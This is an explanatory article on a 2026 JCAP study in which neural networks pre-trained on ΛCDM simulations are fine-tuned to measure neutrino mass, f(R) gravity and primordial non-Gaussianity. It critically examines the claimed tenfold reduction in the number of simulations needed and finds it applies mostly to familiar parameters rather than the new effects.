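# The June 2026 JCAP study of transfer learning in cosmology: how AI trained on known physics can misread new physics

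## What is the standard model of cosmology, and why train AI on simulated universes?

In June 2026 the *Journal of Cosmology and Astroparticle Physics* published a study of neural networks that learn cosmology in two stages: first the standard model, then an extension of it. Krishnaraj, Bayer and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer Learning Beyond the Standard Model*, found that the first stage can cut the number of simulations needed for the second by up to about a factor of ten. They also found that it can leave a network worse at measuring a new effect, in this case the mass of neutrinos, when that effect looks much like one the network already knows. (The year is that of the first version, a workshop paper.)

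### The standard model and its five numbers

Cosmologists call their standard model ΛCDM. CDM stands for cold dark matter, which neither emits nor absorbs light and whose particles move slowly enough to clump together. Λ (lambda) is the cosmological constant, the simplest candidate for dark energy, which is whatever makes the universe's expansion speed up. Lahav and Shah (2026), in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, put dark energy at about 70% of the energy in today's universe, dark matter at 25% and ordinary matter at 5%. Einstein introduced Λ in 1917 to obtain a static universe. Cosmologists brought it back in a different role after 1998, when two teams found that exploding stars seemed to be racing away from Earth under some unidentified repulsion (Quanta Magazine, *What Makes Up the Cosmos?*, 2026).

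In the ΛCDM model, the early universe was almost perfectly smooth, with faint ripples in its density. Gravity pulled matter from the less dense regions into the denser ones until the ripples grew into a web of galaxies, clusters and near-empty voids. Meanwhile, dark energy stretched space and slowed this growth. The model predicts the statistics of the web, but not the position of any particular galaxy. A small set of parameters determines those statistics, and the study varies five of them.

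| Parameter | What it measures | Range in the study's ΛCDM simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Ωm | Share of today's energy density that is matter of any kind | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| Ωb | Share that is ordinary matter | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| h | Today's expansion rate, in units of 100 km per second per megaparsec | 0.50 to 0.90 |
| ns | Balance between long and short ripples in the early universe; below 1, the long ones are slightly stronger | 0.80 to 1.20 |
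| σ8 | How strongly matter clumps today | 0.60 to 1.00 |

Much of the study turns on σ8, so it deserves a closer look. Imagine dropping spheres at random into the universe, each with a radius of 8 megaparsecs divided by h, which comes to nearly 40 million light-years, and weighing the matter inside. σ8 is the typical fractional difference between one sphere and the average sphere. A value of 0.8 means, roughly, that the contents differ from the average by 80%. (Strictly, cosmologists calculate σ8 by growing the early ripples forward with a simplified theory of gravity, so it describes the starting conditions as much as the present web.)

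The ranges in the table are far wider than the real uncertainty. Adame, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *DESI DR2 Results IV*, assumed ΛCDM and found Ωm = 0.304 ± 0.003 and h = 0.681 ± 0.002. They combined data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies and quasars from a telescope in Arizona, with measurements of the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the hot early universe. A network trained on Ωm values from 0.10 to 0.50 therefore learns mostly from simulated universes that observations have already ruled out. This is normal practice because a network needs examples above and below the true values.

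### Three extensions

Neutrinos are light particles that barely interact with anything, and they come in three kinds. The study's version of ΛCDM gives them no mass. Real neutrinos do have mass, because they change from one kind to another in flight, which they could not do if all three were massless. Experiments on these oscillations measure only the differences between the squared masses, so they give a minimum for the sum of the three masses, Mν, but not its value. *Relaxing DESI DR2 BAO Constraints on ∑mν with Planck and SPT-3G 2018* (2026) puts the minimum at about 0.06 electronvolts (eV) if the masses follow the normal ordering, with two light and one heavier, and about 0.10 eV if they follow the inverted one. An electron has a mass of 511,000 eV. The KATRIN experiment in Germany sets an upper limit of 0.45 eV on the mass of the electron neutrino. Calling massive neutrinos "beyond ΛCDM"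 is thus partly a matter of convention. Physicists already accept that neutrinos have mass, though they don't know the value of Mν, and many ΛCDM analyses, including DESI's, set it to 0.06 eV.

Modified gravity is more speculative. Einstein's general relativity follows from a single expression, the action, whose gravitational part is the Ricci scalar R, a measure of how strongly space-time curves at each point. In f(R) gravity, theorists add a function of R to that part. This is equivalent to adding a field that carries an extra attractive force, which makes matter clump faster over cosmic distances. Krishnaraj and colleagues used simulations of a version proposed by Wayne Hu and Ignacy Sawicki, in which the extra force fades in dense surroundings such as the solar system, where general relativity has passed precise tests. The parameter fR0 sets the strength of the change. In the simulations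 it ranges from zero, which gives general relativity, to −3 × 10⁻⁴.

The last extension leaves gravity and the contents of the universe alone and alters the ripples at the start. ΛCDM takes these to be Gaussian: their heights follow a bell curve, and ripples of different wavelengths are statistically independent of one another. Primordial non-Gaussianity is any departure from this, and its strength goes by the symbol fNL. In the *local* type, the true ripple field Φ is a Gaussian field φ plus a small contribution from its own square:

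Φ = φ + fNL (φ² − ⟨φ²⟩),

where the angle brackets mean an average over all space. The squared term ties short ripples to long ones, so that the short ripples are stronger in some stretches of a long ripple than in others. In the *equilateral* type the link is strongest among ripples of about the same wavelength. The distinction matters because different theories of inflation, the burst of very rapid expansion that most cosmologists think produced the ripples, predict different types. The study's simulations let fNL run from −300 to 300 for the local type and from −600 to 600 for the equilateral.

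### Why physicists suspect that ΛCDM is incomplete

None of these is the extension with the best evidence behind it at present. That is evolving dark energy, which the study does not try to measure. Physicists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. A cosmological constant has w = −1 for ever. To allow for change, they commonly write

w(a) = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a),

where a is the size of the universe relative to today, so that w₀ is the present value and wₐ says how different it was in the past. ΛCDM corresponds to w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0.

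In 2025 DESI's galaxy data, combined with the microwave background and a catalogue of supernovae, departed from those values by 4.2 standard deviations (4.2σ). Lahav and Shah report that better calibration of the supernovae has since reduced the gap to between 3.2σ and 3.4σ. The newest DESI analysis, by Adame and colleagues, finds a gap of 2.7σ using only DESI and the microwave background. Adding supernovae raises it to 3.2σ, or to between 3.0σ and 3.5σ depending on the catalogue. Chance alone would produce a 3.2σ gap about once in 700 tries, and a 5σ gap, the usual threshold for a discovery, about once in 1.7 million. Lahav and Shah say that in Bayesian terms 3.2σ amounts to odds of roughly five to one for evolving dark energy, which they consider too low to be confident in it.

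Other results from 2026 are mixed. *Supernovae Unite* (2026), which merges two of the main supernova catalogues, still finds a better fit with evolving dark energy, at w₀ = −0.86 and wₐ = −0.60. *SPT-3G D1* (2026), which analyses South Pole Telescope data, notes that two of the three supernova samples now favour evolving dark energy at less than 3σ. The new measurement in the latest DESI paper, based on the light that hydrogen absorbs in front of distant quasars, agrees well with ΛCDM and lies about 2σ from the best-fitting evolving model. Some astronomers are still persuaded, including Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, who told Govert Schilling that she was "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected (*Dark energy could be fading*, 2026). The evidence looks like a serious hint that has weakened a little as the data improved.

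Cosmological limits on neutrino mass depend on what is assumed about dark energy. If dark energy is constant, Adame and colleagues find that the sum of the neutrino masses, Mν, must be below 0.0592 eV at 95% confidence. Oscillation experiments put the minimum at 0.059 eV, so most of the probability in the DESI analysis lies at masses too small for either possible ordering of the neutrino masses. If dark energy may evolve, the limit loosens to 0.166 eV, or 0.128 eV with supernovae included, and the conflict goes away. The limit also depends on which masses the analysis allows from the outset. *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results* (2026) reports a much looser limit of 0.22 eV from that survey and the microwave background, mainly because it excludes masses below 0.06 eV, while DESI's analysis allows any mass above zero.

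So an astronomer cannot infer a neutrino mass from observations without first deciding what else the universe may contain. Cosmologists call this problem a degeneracy. Changes in two parameters alter the data in nearly the same way, so an assumption about one shifts the answer for the other. Neutrino mass is degenerate with dark energy in this example and with σ8 in the study.

### Two ways to summarise a map of matter

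A map of the matter in a large volume holds too much detail to compare with theory point by point, and the exact positions of the matter are random. Cosmologists therefore usually summarize the map with its power spectrum. They treat the map as a sum of waves of many wavelengths, much as a sound can be broken into pure tones, and plot the strength of the waves at each wavelength. The horizontal axis shows the wavenumber k, which is larger for shorter waves, so "high k" means small scales. A larger σ8 raises the whole curve, because the power increases as the square of σ8. The other parameters change the curve's shape.

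Massive neutrinos lower it at the small-scale end. They move so fast for most of cosmic history that they stream out of small clumps instead of settling there. They still count towards the total mass, but they add little to the pull that makes a small clump grow, and everything else in the clump gathers more slowly too. For small masses a standard approximation puts the loss of power at

ΔP/P ≈ −8 fν,

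where fν is the share of all matter that consists of neutrinos. With Mν = 0.1 eV that share is about 0.8%, and the power on small scales falls by about 6%. A universe with massless neutrinos and a σ8 only 3% lower would lose the same amount there. The two cases differ on large scales, where neutrinos cluster like everything else and the power stays up, but a finite map contains few long waves, so that end of the curve is noisy.

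Clustering alone therefore gives rather loose limits. *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 joint power spectrum and bispectrum analysis* (2026) obtains Mν < 0.36 eV from DESI's first data release by itself, and Mν < 0.10 eV when microwave background data are added.

The power spectrum also discards information. For a Gaussian field it is a complete description, and the early universe was at least very close to Gaussian. Gravity then spoils this by pulling matter into filaments and knots. Someone could scramble the alignment of the waves in today's map, turn the cosmic web into featureless noise, and leave the power spectrum exactly as it was. Semenzato, Wandelt and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Equivariant Marks for Contrastive Cosmological Inference*, describe two ways of recovering what is lost. One can measure correlations among three or more points, which quickly becomes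 expensive. Or one can multiply the map by a weight, or mark, that depends on the local density, and then take an ordinary power spectrum of the result. The classical mark is

M = [(1 + δs) / (1 + δs + δR)]ᵖ.

Here δR is the local excess density, averaged over a distance R. It is 0 where the density is average and −1 where there is nothing. The constants δs and p control how sharply the weight responds. With δs = 0.25 and p = 2, a place of average density gets a weight of 1. A void with a fifth of the average density gets nearly 8, and a region at five times the average gets about 0.06, so the marked map mostly shows the voids.

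This helps in studying neutrinos, which make up a larger share of the matter in voids than elsewhere. Much of the other matter has left the voids, but neutrinos move too fast to fall into the surrounding clumps, so they remain spread throughout. Krishnaraj and colleagues ran their neutrino test with both summaries for this reason. The marked power spectrum is much more sensitive than the ordinary one to both Mν and σ8. Only the marked version showed the loss of accuracy that made the study notable.

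### Learning from simulated universes

Turning a summary back into parameters is an inverse problem. Bayes' theorem states what the answer should look like:

p(θ | x) = p(x | θ) p(θ) / p(x).

In words, the probability of the parameters θ given the data x (the posterior) depends on how probable those data would be if θ were true (the likelihood) and on what one believed beforehand (the prior). The likelihood is where the difficulty lies. Thiele (2026), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology*, explains that an exact calculation would have to add up every arrangement of initial ripples that could have led to the observed map. For simple summaries a bell-curve approximation often does the job. For others nobody has a usable formula. A computer can still produce examples, however, and simulation-based inference replaces the missing formula with a large number of them. It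 goes like this:

1. Choose parameters. The analyst draws many sets of values from the allowed ranges, usually with a scheme that spreads them evenly, such as a Latin hypercube, because purely random draws leave gaps.
2. Simulate. For each set, a program lays down random ripples and follows the matter under gravity until the present day.
3. Summarise. Each finished universe, with its hundred million or more particles, shrinks to a short list of numbers such as a power spectrum.
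4. Train. A neural network receives the summaries and adjusts its internal weights until it can recover the parameters that went in. This is possible because the analyst chose those parameters and so knows every answer.
5. Apply. The trained network receives the summary of the real sky and returns an estimate for the real universe.

In the versions that Thiele reviews, the network gives the whole posterior, directly or indirectly, including error bars. Krishnaraj and colleagues used a simpler network that gives one number for each parameter. They rescaled each parameter to run from 0 to 1 and trained the network to minimise the mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between predicted and true values. With enough examples, the output of such a network approaches the average of the posterior, a sensible best guess without an uncertainty. They also stopped before the fifth step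 and tested the network on simulated universes it had not seen, whose true parameter values they knew.

The method can go wrong in two main ways, according to Thiele. The network may have trained badly, often because there were too few simulations. Or the simulations may leave out something in the real universe, which statisticians call model misspecification. Common calibration checks catch only bad training, because they test the network on more output from the same simulator. A network trained only on simulations with massless neutrinos could pass every check and still give wrong results for a universe where neutrinos have mass.

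The obvious protection is to simulate the extended models as well, but this takes a lot of computing. Each of the study's ΛCDM simulations follows 512³ particles of matter, about 134 million, in a box 1,000 megaparsecs (divided by h) on a side. A run with massive neutrinos needs another 134 million particles to represent them. A run with f(R) gravity must also solve a slow, nonlinear equation for the extra field as the matter moves. Non-Gaussian ripples are a partial exception, since they change only the starting conditions. But every extension adds at least one parameter that the simulations have to cover, and there are many possible extensions. The public Quijote collection, from which the study draws, has 32,768 simulations in its main ΛCDM set, compared with 2,000 in the massive-neutrino set and 1,000 for each type of non-Gaussianity. Thiele names training on limited simulation budgets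 as the critical problem for the whole approach.

### Transfer learning and negative transfer

Transfer learning is meant to get around the shortage by reusing earlier training. In pre-training, the network learns a task with plentiful examples, here recovering the five parameters from ΛCDM simulations. In fine-tuning, it starts from the weights it already has and is trained on the scarcer examples of the target task, here from a beyond-ΛCDM model. The baseline is a network trained from scratch, which starts with random weights and is trained only on the beyond-ΛCDM simulations. The hope is that most of what the network learns about, say, how Ωm affects a power spectrum remains true when neutrinos gain mass or gravity changes slightly.

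Cosmologists had already used transfer learning to go from coarse simulations, which need little computing power, to detailed ones of the same physics, which need much more. Krishnaraj and colleagues asked whether it also works when the physics changes. This is harder because some of what the network learned in the first stage may then be wrong.

When the earlier learning hurts, the result is negative transfer. Let n be the number of beyond-ΛCDM simulations available for training. Negative transfer occurs at n if

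error(pre-trained, n) > error(from scratch, n),

with both networks tested on the same unseen universes. The comparison is relative, so a network can suffer negative transfer and still measure a parameter quite well, just less well than it would have done without the head start. It can also suffer at one value of n and recover at another, or lose accuracy on two parameters while its total error over all of them improves. And n leaves out the simulations that went into pre-training. A tenfold saving in n is a saving in computing time only if the ΛCDM simulations already exist or cost much less to run.

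## How did the study test a network trained on known physics?

Veena Krishnaraj, Christian Kragh Jespersen and Peter Melchior of Princeton University, and Adrian Bayer of Princeton and the Flatiron Institute in New York, released the study in October 2025. It appeared as a preprint and as a paper for a workshop on machine learning and the physical sciences at NeurIPS, a major AI conference. Yamamoto and Bayer (2026) cite the journal version as JCAP 06 (2026) 026 in *FastPM*, a follow-up on kinds of pre-training that need less computation. The details below come from the workshop version.

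Besides needing fewer simulations, Krishnaraj and colleagues had the more ambitious aim of finding out whether a network trained on ΛCDM could serve as a "foundation model" for physics beyond ΛCDM. AI researchers use that term for a large network that others adapt to many tasks.

### The simulated universes

All the data come from the Quijote simulations, a public suite of more than 82,000 runs. Its makers designed it to measure how much information different summaries of the universe contain, and to train machine-learning programs. Krishnaraj and colleagues used five sets from it, assigning 70% of each to training, 15% to validation (checking progress and choosing settings) and 15% to the final test.

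| Set | Runs | Training share | New parameters | The five ΛCDM parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ΛCDM, for pre-training | 32,768 | about 22,900 | none | all vary |
| Massive neutrinos | 2,000 | 1,400 | Mν from 0.01 to 1.0 eV; w from −1.3 to −0.7 | all vary |
| f(R) gravity with massive neutrinos | 2,048 | about 1,430 | fR0 from −3 × 10⁻⁴ to 0; Mν from 0.01 to 1.0 eV | all vary |
| Equilateral non-Gaussianity | 1,000 | 700 | fNL from −600 to 600 | all vary except Ωb |
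| Local non-Gaussianity | 1,000 | 700 | fNL from −300 to 300 | none vary |

The ΛCDM set covers its parameter ranges far more densely than the others. Its 32,768 runs are enough for a grid with eight values for each of the five parameters (8⁵). The neutrino set has 2,000 runs for seven parameters, slightly fewer than a grid with three values each would need (3⁷ = 2,187). In the main experiments, Krishnaraj and colleagues pre-trained the network on 22,000 ΛCDM runs, nearly all of those set aside for training. They also tried 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 runs to see how much pre-training is enough.

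The simulated neutrino masses are generally much higher than the real one probably is. Only about a fifth of the simulated universes have Mν below 0.2 eV, where most current cosmological limits lie. An average error over this set therefore reflects the network's accuracy for heavy neutrinos more than for realistic ones.

In f(R) gravity, σ8 is ambiguous because the extra force makes matter clump more by today than it would have under general relativity from the same start. σ8 could mean the actual value or the value general relativity would have given. Krishnaraj and colleagues trained the network to recover the second, because that is what σ8 meant during pre-training.

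Unlike the other sets, the local non-Gaussianity set keeps all five ΛCDM parameters fixed (Ωm is always 0.3175, for example) and varies only fNL. The study includes it to show what happens when the spread of the ΛCDM parameters differs between the two stages of training. The equilateral set has a milder version of this mismatch, with Ωb fixed at 0.049.

The sets also differ in ways unrelated to new physics. Every run begins at redshift 127, when the universe was 128 times smaller than now, and the program has to shift the particles off a regular grid to create the first ripples. According to the Quijote simulations' *Structure and types* page, the ΛCDM and non-Gaussian runs do this with a second-order formula, while the neutrino and f(R) runs use the simpler Zel'dovich approximation, which moves each particle along a straight line. The ΛCDM runs also compute forces slightly more precisely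 than the rest of the suite, according to the Quijote simulations' *Big Sobol Sequence* page. A pre-trained network therefore has to adapt to a small change in numerical method as well as the change in physics, though the effect is probably minor because the runs start so early.

The documentation gives an Ωb range of 0.03 to 0.07 for the f(R) set, the same as for the neutrino set, but the workshop version gives the f(R) set the wider ΛCDM range of 0.02 to 0.08. The discrepancy matters little because Krishnaraj and colleagues rescaled Ωb by the wider range everywhere.

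### Why a single snapshot cannot reveal w

The neutrino simulations also differ in w, which describes dark energy's pressure, but the network never estimates it. Although there are hints that dark energy evolves, these simulations don't model that, because w stays constant within each one.

The reason lies in how w acts. As the Quijote simulations' *Dark energy* page explains, a run with a different w is an ordinary simulation with a different expansion history. Dark energy does not gather into clumps in these runs. It only changes how fast space expands, and therefore how quickly matter can clump. While the ripples are still small, and leaving neutrinos aside, the power spectrum at an earlier time is simply a scaled copy of today's:

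P(k, a) = P(k, today) × [D(a) / D(today)]².

Here D, the growth factor, measures how much the ripples have grown by the time the universe reaches the relative size a. Changing w alters how D changes over time. But σ8 is defined by today's clumping and set before the simulation runs. The program then gives the early ripples whatever strength will produce that σ8. Two universes with w = −0.7 and w = −1.3, and otherwise the same parameters, therefore start with ripples of different strength and end up with nearly the same power spectrum. Dense regions keep a faint trace of how the ripples grew, since their growth no longer follows the formula, but it is easily lost in the random scatter between universes. An earlier snapshot wouldn't help much either, because changing w would raise or lower the whole power spectrum, just as changing σ8 does.

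Real surveys can get around this in two ways. They observe distant galaxies as they were long ago, so clumping can be compared at several times. They also infer distances from redshifts by assuming an expansion history, and a wrong assumption stretches or squashes the map in a detectable way. The study's data lack both clues, because the power spectrum is calculated at one moment from the particles' true positions.

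Krishnaraj and colleagues tried to include w in early tests. The network learned nothing meaningful about it, and including it seemed to make the other estimates worse, so they left it out of the outputs. The parameter remains in the neutrino simulations as a small source of scatter.

### The network

The network is simple. Its input is the height of the power spectrum at 79 evenly spaced wavenumbers from 0.0089 to 0.5 h per megaparsec, which correspond to wavelengths from about 700/h down to about 13/h megaparsecs. Half of the neutrino tests use the marked power spectrum instead.

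The 79 numbers are not equally reliable. A box of this size contains only 13 independent waves in the longest-wavelength bin, so the number for that bin varies randomly by about 28% from one universe to the next. The shortest-wavelength bin averages over nearly 40,000 waves, so its number varies by only about half a percent, or somewhat more once gravity has correlated the waves. A network that minimises its error will tend to rely on the small scales, where the effects of massive neutrinos also appear.

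The numbers then pass through up to three hidden layers. Each layer multiplies its input x by a table of weights W, adds a constant b to each result, and bends the outcome:

output = f(Wx + b), where f(z) = z if z is positive and 0.2z if it is negative.

Without the bend, a stack of layers would be no more flexible than a single layer. The last layer uses a different function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which keeps every output between 0 and 1 to match the rescaled parameters. Training processes 32 simulations at a time, adjusting all the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the mean squared error. It stops when the error on the validation simulations has not improved by more than one part in a million for 50 passes through the data, or after 1,000 passes.

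Krishnaraj and colleagues used Optuna to choose the number of layers, the number of neurons per layer (from 4 to 500) and the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment to the weights. Optuna is a program that trains many versions of a network, tries new settings close to those that worked, and abandons unpromising versions early. Over 100 trials, it also tuned two safeguards against memorising the training data: weight decay, which steadily pulls weights towards zero, and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. The largest permitted network has about 540,000 adjustable numbers. With 50 neutrino simulations to learn from, about the fewest used in the study, that is over 10,000 adjustable numbers for each simulated universe, so a head start from pretraining might help.

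Fine-tuning uses lower learning rates than pre-training. Optuna could pick any value between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹ for pre-training, but only between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³ for fine-tuning. Smaller steps keep the network's weights close to their pre-trained values. This preserves what the network learned that is still correct, but makes it slower to discard the rest.

### The unscored output

A network pre-trained on ΛCDM needs five outputs. Measuring neutrino mass as well requires a sixth, which Krishnaraj and colleagues included from the start and called a dummy node. The network for f(R) gravity with massive neutrinos has two dummy nodes because that model adds two parameters.

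During pre-training the network produces a number at the dummy node for every simulation, and the training program ignores it. Writing ŷ for the network's estimates and y for the true values, the error for one simulated universe is

E = ⅕ [(ŷ₁ − y₁)² + (ŷ₂ − y₂)² + (ŷ₃ − y₃)² + (ŷ₄ − y₄)² + (ŷ₅ − y₅)²],

with no term for ŷ₆. Since the dummy's value cannot change the error, the weights that lead to it get no nudges. They end pre-training about as random as they began, except that weight decay may have shrunk them. If it shrinks them almost to zero, the dummy's output settles at 0.5, which on the rescaled axis means a neutrino mass of about 0.5 eV, whatever the power spectrum looks like.

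When fine-tuning begins, the training program starts comparing the sixth node's output, ŷ₆, with the true Mν of each simulated universe and adds the squared difference to the error. The resulting adjustments spread backwards through the network, changing both the weights that lead directly to the sixth node and the weights of the hidden layers, which all six outputs share. This sharing makes transfer possible, but it also means that learning to measure a new parameter can disturb the measurement of an old one.

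Krishnaraj and colleagues justify the dummy node by citing earlier research in which spare units or narrow layers made a network's learned features easier to reuse. They hoped the spare capacity would help the network keep what it had learned about ΛCDM while leaving room for something new.

### Two rival set-ups

They compared this design with two common alternatives.

In one design, the network has five outputs during pre-training. The sixth is added for fine-tuning with random starting weights, while the rest of the network keeps its pre-trained values. This is very close to the dummy-node design. The dummy output has no effect on the error during pre-training, so it cannot shape the hidden layers, which should turn out much the same in both designs apart from luck and differences in tuning. The main systematic difference is the effect of weight decay on the dummy's weights. It is therefore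 a little surprising that the dummy-node design did better than this one, and best of all three.

The other alternative freezes the network's weights after pre-training. Krishnaraj and colleagues narrowed the network's last hidden layer to 10 neurons, the width they had found to work best, and trained it on ΛCDM as before. They then ran each beyond-ΛCDM power spectrum through the frozen network and recorded the values of those 10 neurons, reducing each spectrum from 79 numbers to 10. A new network, the "head", learned to estimate all the parameters, old and new, from those 10 numbers alone.

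This is a popular way of reusing large networks, because the part that takes the most computation is trained only once and the head can be small. But the frozen part learned which features of a power spectrum to keep by training on universes in which neutrinos have no mass. If a detail helps distinguish neutrino mass from σ8 but didn't help measure the five ΛCDM parameters, the 10 numbers passed to the head may omit it, and training the head cannot recover it. In the other two designs, fine-tuning can still change every layer.

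### What the study compares

Krishnaraj and colleagues mainly measure the networks' error on the test simulations. They plot it against n, the number of beyond-ΛCDM training simulations, for both the pre-trained networks and the baseline trained from scratch. At each n, they plot the median error of the ten best-performing networks from the tuning, with bars from the 16th to the 84th percentile. The bars show how much these networks differ from one another, so they are not a confidence interval for the benefit of pre-training.

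When a parameter's range is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical miss of a tenth of the range, which is 0.04 for σ8 and about 0.1 eV for Mν. A network that always output 0.5 would have a mean squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083, on any parameter spread evenly over its range. The study also reports a total error, which appears to be the sum of the rescaled errors of all the parameters. In the neutrino test, the always-0.5 network would have a total error of about 0.45. The curves for single parameters seem to use each parameter's own units, so an error for σ8 must be divided by 0.16 (the square of its 0.4 range) before it can be compared with the total.

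The study's counts of training simulations leave out the validation set, which is used to decide when training stops. The study shrinks the training set to test how well the network performs with few examples, but it keeps the validation set at full size, which is 300 runs for massive neutrinos. A result for n = 50 therefore depends on 350 neutrino simulations with known parameters, in addition to the 300 in the test set. Yamamoto and Bayer follow the same convention and state openly that their counts exclude the 100 simulations used for validation. The convention doesn't favour the pre-trained network or the baseline, since both use the same validation runs. Still, a cosmologist with only 50 simulations in all should expect larger errors than the curves show.

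The conditions are also much simpler than those of a real survey. The power spectrum describes all the matter in the box, most of which no telescope can see, and the data contain no instrumental noise. Bayer says in Gizmodo's *AI Learned How the Universe Works* (2026) that the team's next tests will include noise, gaps in a survey's sky coverage and uncertainty about how galaxies form.

In each of these comparisons, the network trains on labelled examples of the new physics before the test. For neutrino mass, it trains on dozens or hundreds of universes with massive neutrinos, each labelled with the correct value of Mν. The study measures how many such examples a network needs and how accurate it becomes with them. Krishnaraj and colleagues did not test whether a network trained only on ΛCDM would detect that something was wrong when given a universe with massive neutrinos. Such a network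 has no trained output for neutrino mass, and its design gives it no way to indicate that a power spectrum fits none of the universes it was trained on. The network in the neutrino test also doesn't have to determine whether neutrinos have mass, only how much, because every universe in that set has an Mν of at least 0.01 eV.

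## How many simulations did prior training save?

The clearest saving came in the neutrino test with the ordinary power spectrum. Krishnaraj and colleagues found that the pre-trained network needed almost ten times fewer neutrino simulations than a network trained from scratch to reach the same total error. Pre-training also lowered the total error in the tests of f(R) gravity and equilateral non-Gaussianity, though the researchers give no ratio for those. It made no difference in the test of local non-Gaussianity. All of these results are for the dummy-node design, the best of the three.

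### The gains in each test

The saving is a ratio between two numbers of simulations that lead to the same error E:

saving(E) = n(from scratch, E) / n(pre-trained, E).

The saving depends on the error level E at which the two networks are compared. The full neutrino training set has 1,400 simulations and the smallest subset about 50, so the ratio of simulations needed without prior training to those needed with it could not have exceeded 28 at any error level. The workshop version gives a ratio of almost ten, but not the error at which it applies. It also reports that the two networks measure individual parameters about equally well once the training set is large, so prior training matters mainly when simulations are scarce.

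The same head start can be described as a tenfold saving in simulations or as a modest gain in accuracy, because the error falls slowly as n grows. The total-error axis for this test runs from 0.14 to 0.26. Even if one network's error fell across that whole range as n grew 28-fold, ten times more simulations would lower the total error by only about a third on average, and the typical miss (its square root) by about a fifth.

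With the marked power spectrum, the pre-trained network again had a lower total error at every n, but the advantage was small. With few simulations, it did worse on σ8 and Mν.

The f(R) results resemble those for neutrinos with the ordinary power spectrum. Pre-training gives a noticeable advantage, which is largest when simulations are few. In the equilateral test, pre-training helps with most of the parameters. Krishnaraj and colleagues attribute this to mild degeneracies. For example, the equilateral signal barely changes how the power spectrum depends on h, so what the network learned about h in pre-training stays correct.

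Pretraining made little difference in the local test because all the simulations share the same five ΛCDM values. A new network can learn to output five constants very quickly, so already knowing how to measure Ωm is no help. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether transfer learning would work for local non-Gaussianity in simulations where all the parameters varied.

### Where the "factor of ten" comes from

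Later accounts of the saving used stronger wording. The results section of the workshop version puts it at "almost an order of magnitude", but only for the total error in the neutrino test with the ordinary power spectrum. The conclusions say that transfer learning can reduce simulation requirements by "up to an order of magnitude", without naming the test. The press release for the journal version says "more than a factor of ten", a larger saving than the workshop version reports anywhere. Tech Times' *Transfer Learning Slashes Cosmology AI Costs* (2026) then reported that simulation *costs* can drop by a factor of ten, which refers to money and computing time rather than the number of simulations. That figure also leaves out the 22,000 simulations used for pre-training.

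### Which parameters improved

A cosmologist who simulates massive neutrinos mostly wants to know Mν, and the total error is a poor guide to the error on any single parameter. An appendix to the workshop version breaks the error down by parameter. With the ordinary power spectrum, pre-training modestly improved the estimates of some ΛCDM parameters when there were very few neutrino simulations, but it did little or nothing for σ8 and Mν at any n.

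The axes of the error plots show roughly how this adds up to a lower total. The table below gives the range of each axis for the dummy-node network, first in the parameter's own units and then rescaled. The last column gives the rescaled error from always guessing the mean. This is 1/12, or about 0.083, for every parameter except Ωb, where it is lower because the neutrino simulations cover only two-thirds of the range used for rescaling. The ranges are bounds on where the curves can lie, not measured values.

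| Parameter | Mean squared error, own units | Rescaled | Always guessing the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ωm | 0.0005 to 0.00225 | 0.003 to 0.014 | 0.083 |
| Ωb | 0.00006 to 0.00014 | 0.017 to 0.039 | 0.037 |
| h | 0.005 to 0.010 | 0.031 to 0.063 | 0.083 |
| ns | 0.002 to 0.009 | 0.013 to 0.056 | 0.083 |
| σ8 | 0.0002 to 0.0018 | 0.001 to 0.011 | 0.083 |
| Mν | 0.065 to 0.085 | 0.066 to 0.087 | 0.083 |

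The rescaled ranges add up to between 0.13 and 0.27, and the axis for the total runs from 0.14 to 0.26, so the total seems to be a plain sum of rescaled errors.

About 70% of the room for improvement in that sum comes from ns, h and Ωb, and only about 7% from σ8. The first three affect the detailed shape of the power spectrum, which is hard to learn from 50 or 100 examples and easier to learn from 22,000. The network measures σ8 so well that its error could grow ninefold, from one end of the axis to the other, and add just 0.01 to the total. Another of Krishnaraj and colleagues' plots includes the two weaker designs, and its σ8 axis goes up to 0.003, which is still only 0.019 after rescaling. The total can therefore fall even when the network becomes much less accurate on σ8.

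Neutrino mass (Mν) accounts for nearly half of the total error at the low end, but its error barely changes because the network hardly measures Mν at all. The best score for Mν, about 0.065, is only a fifth below the score for always guessing the mean. In the plot with all three designs, the Mν axis extends to 0.095, so some networks may have done worse than guessing the mean, as can happen when a network memorises a small training set.

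The next table applies the same check to every new parameter in the study. It takes the square roots of the axis ranges to get typical errors, then compares them with the typical error from always guessing the mean. That baseline assumes the simulations spread each parameter evenly over its range.

| Test | New parameter | Typical miss, from the axis | Always guessing the mean | Effect of pre-training |
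|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrinos, ordinary power spectrum | Mν | 0.25 to 0.29 eV | 0.29 eV | Little or none |
| Neutrinos, marked power spectrum | Mν | 0.19 to 0.26 eV | 0.29 eV | Worse with few simulations |
| f(R) gravity | fR0 | 0.8 to 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.87 × 10⁻⁴ | Almost none |
| Equilateral non-Gaussianity | fNL | 300 to 360 | 346 | Better |
| Local non-Gaussianity | fNL | 39 to 67 | 173 | None |

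In the f(R) test, the network did little better than guessing at fR0, the strength of modified gravity, and Mν. These two parameters account for two-thirds of its total error at the low end. Pre-training made no difference to fR0, Mν or σ8, and Krishnaraj and colleagues suggest that degeneracies among the three explain why.

The equilateral fNL is the only new parameter that gained from pre-training. But the smallest error on its axis is 300, only 13% below the error from guessing, and the largest is worse than guessing. Part of the gain may have come from the pre-trained network being less prone to memorising its few examples. The workshop version is also a little unclear, because it lists σ8 and Ωb as the only parameters that did not improve, then suggests that the degeneracy between σ8 and fNL may have limited the gains for both.

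The network clearly measured the new parameter in only two of the five cases, local non-Gaussianity and neutrinos with the marked power spectrum, and pre-training did not help measure it in either. In the other three, the power spectrum carried too little information about the new effect for any training method to measure it well. The tenfold saving therefore applies almost entirely to learning to measure familiar parameters in universes that contain a new effect.

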